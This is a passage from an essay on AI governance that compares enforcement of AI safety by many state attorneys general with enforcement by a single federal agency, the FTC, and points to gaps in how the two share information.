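Unpredictability is the more serious objection. A developer that could build a safety program to satisfy a single regulator can't prepare for fifty states' readings of "unfair." An attorney general must persuade a judge before stopping a release, which limits the problem somewhat. It would be more limited if states sued mainly over specific broken promises or skipped precautions that most developers already take, and let legislators decide how much risk is acceptable.

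Several enforcers seem better than one if the main concern is that nobody will try to stop a dangerous launch, because a mistaken lawsuit can be dismissed or settled, while a dangerous release may be impossible to undo. If the more likely mistake is delaying a useful model for a long time, a single national enforcer looks better, though after *Slaughter* that would mean relying heavily on one President's judgment.

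A less obvious flaw in the present arrangement is that the FTC may not be free to act on what it learns, while the states, which are free to act, may lack the same information. The FTC has demanded the incident records and plans to question the executives, but California was still complaining in November that OpenAI had withheld basic facts. Federal law allows the FTC to share confidential material with state officials who agree to protect it, but doesn't require it to. The President can fire the commissioners who would make that decision.
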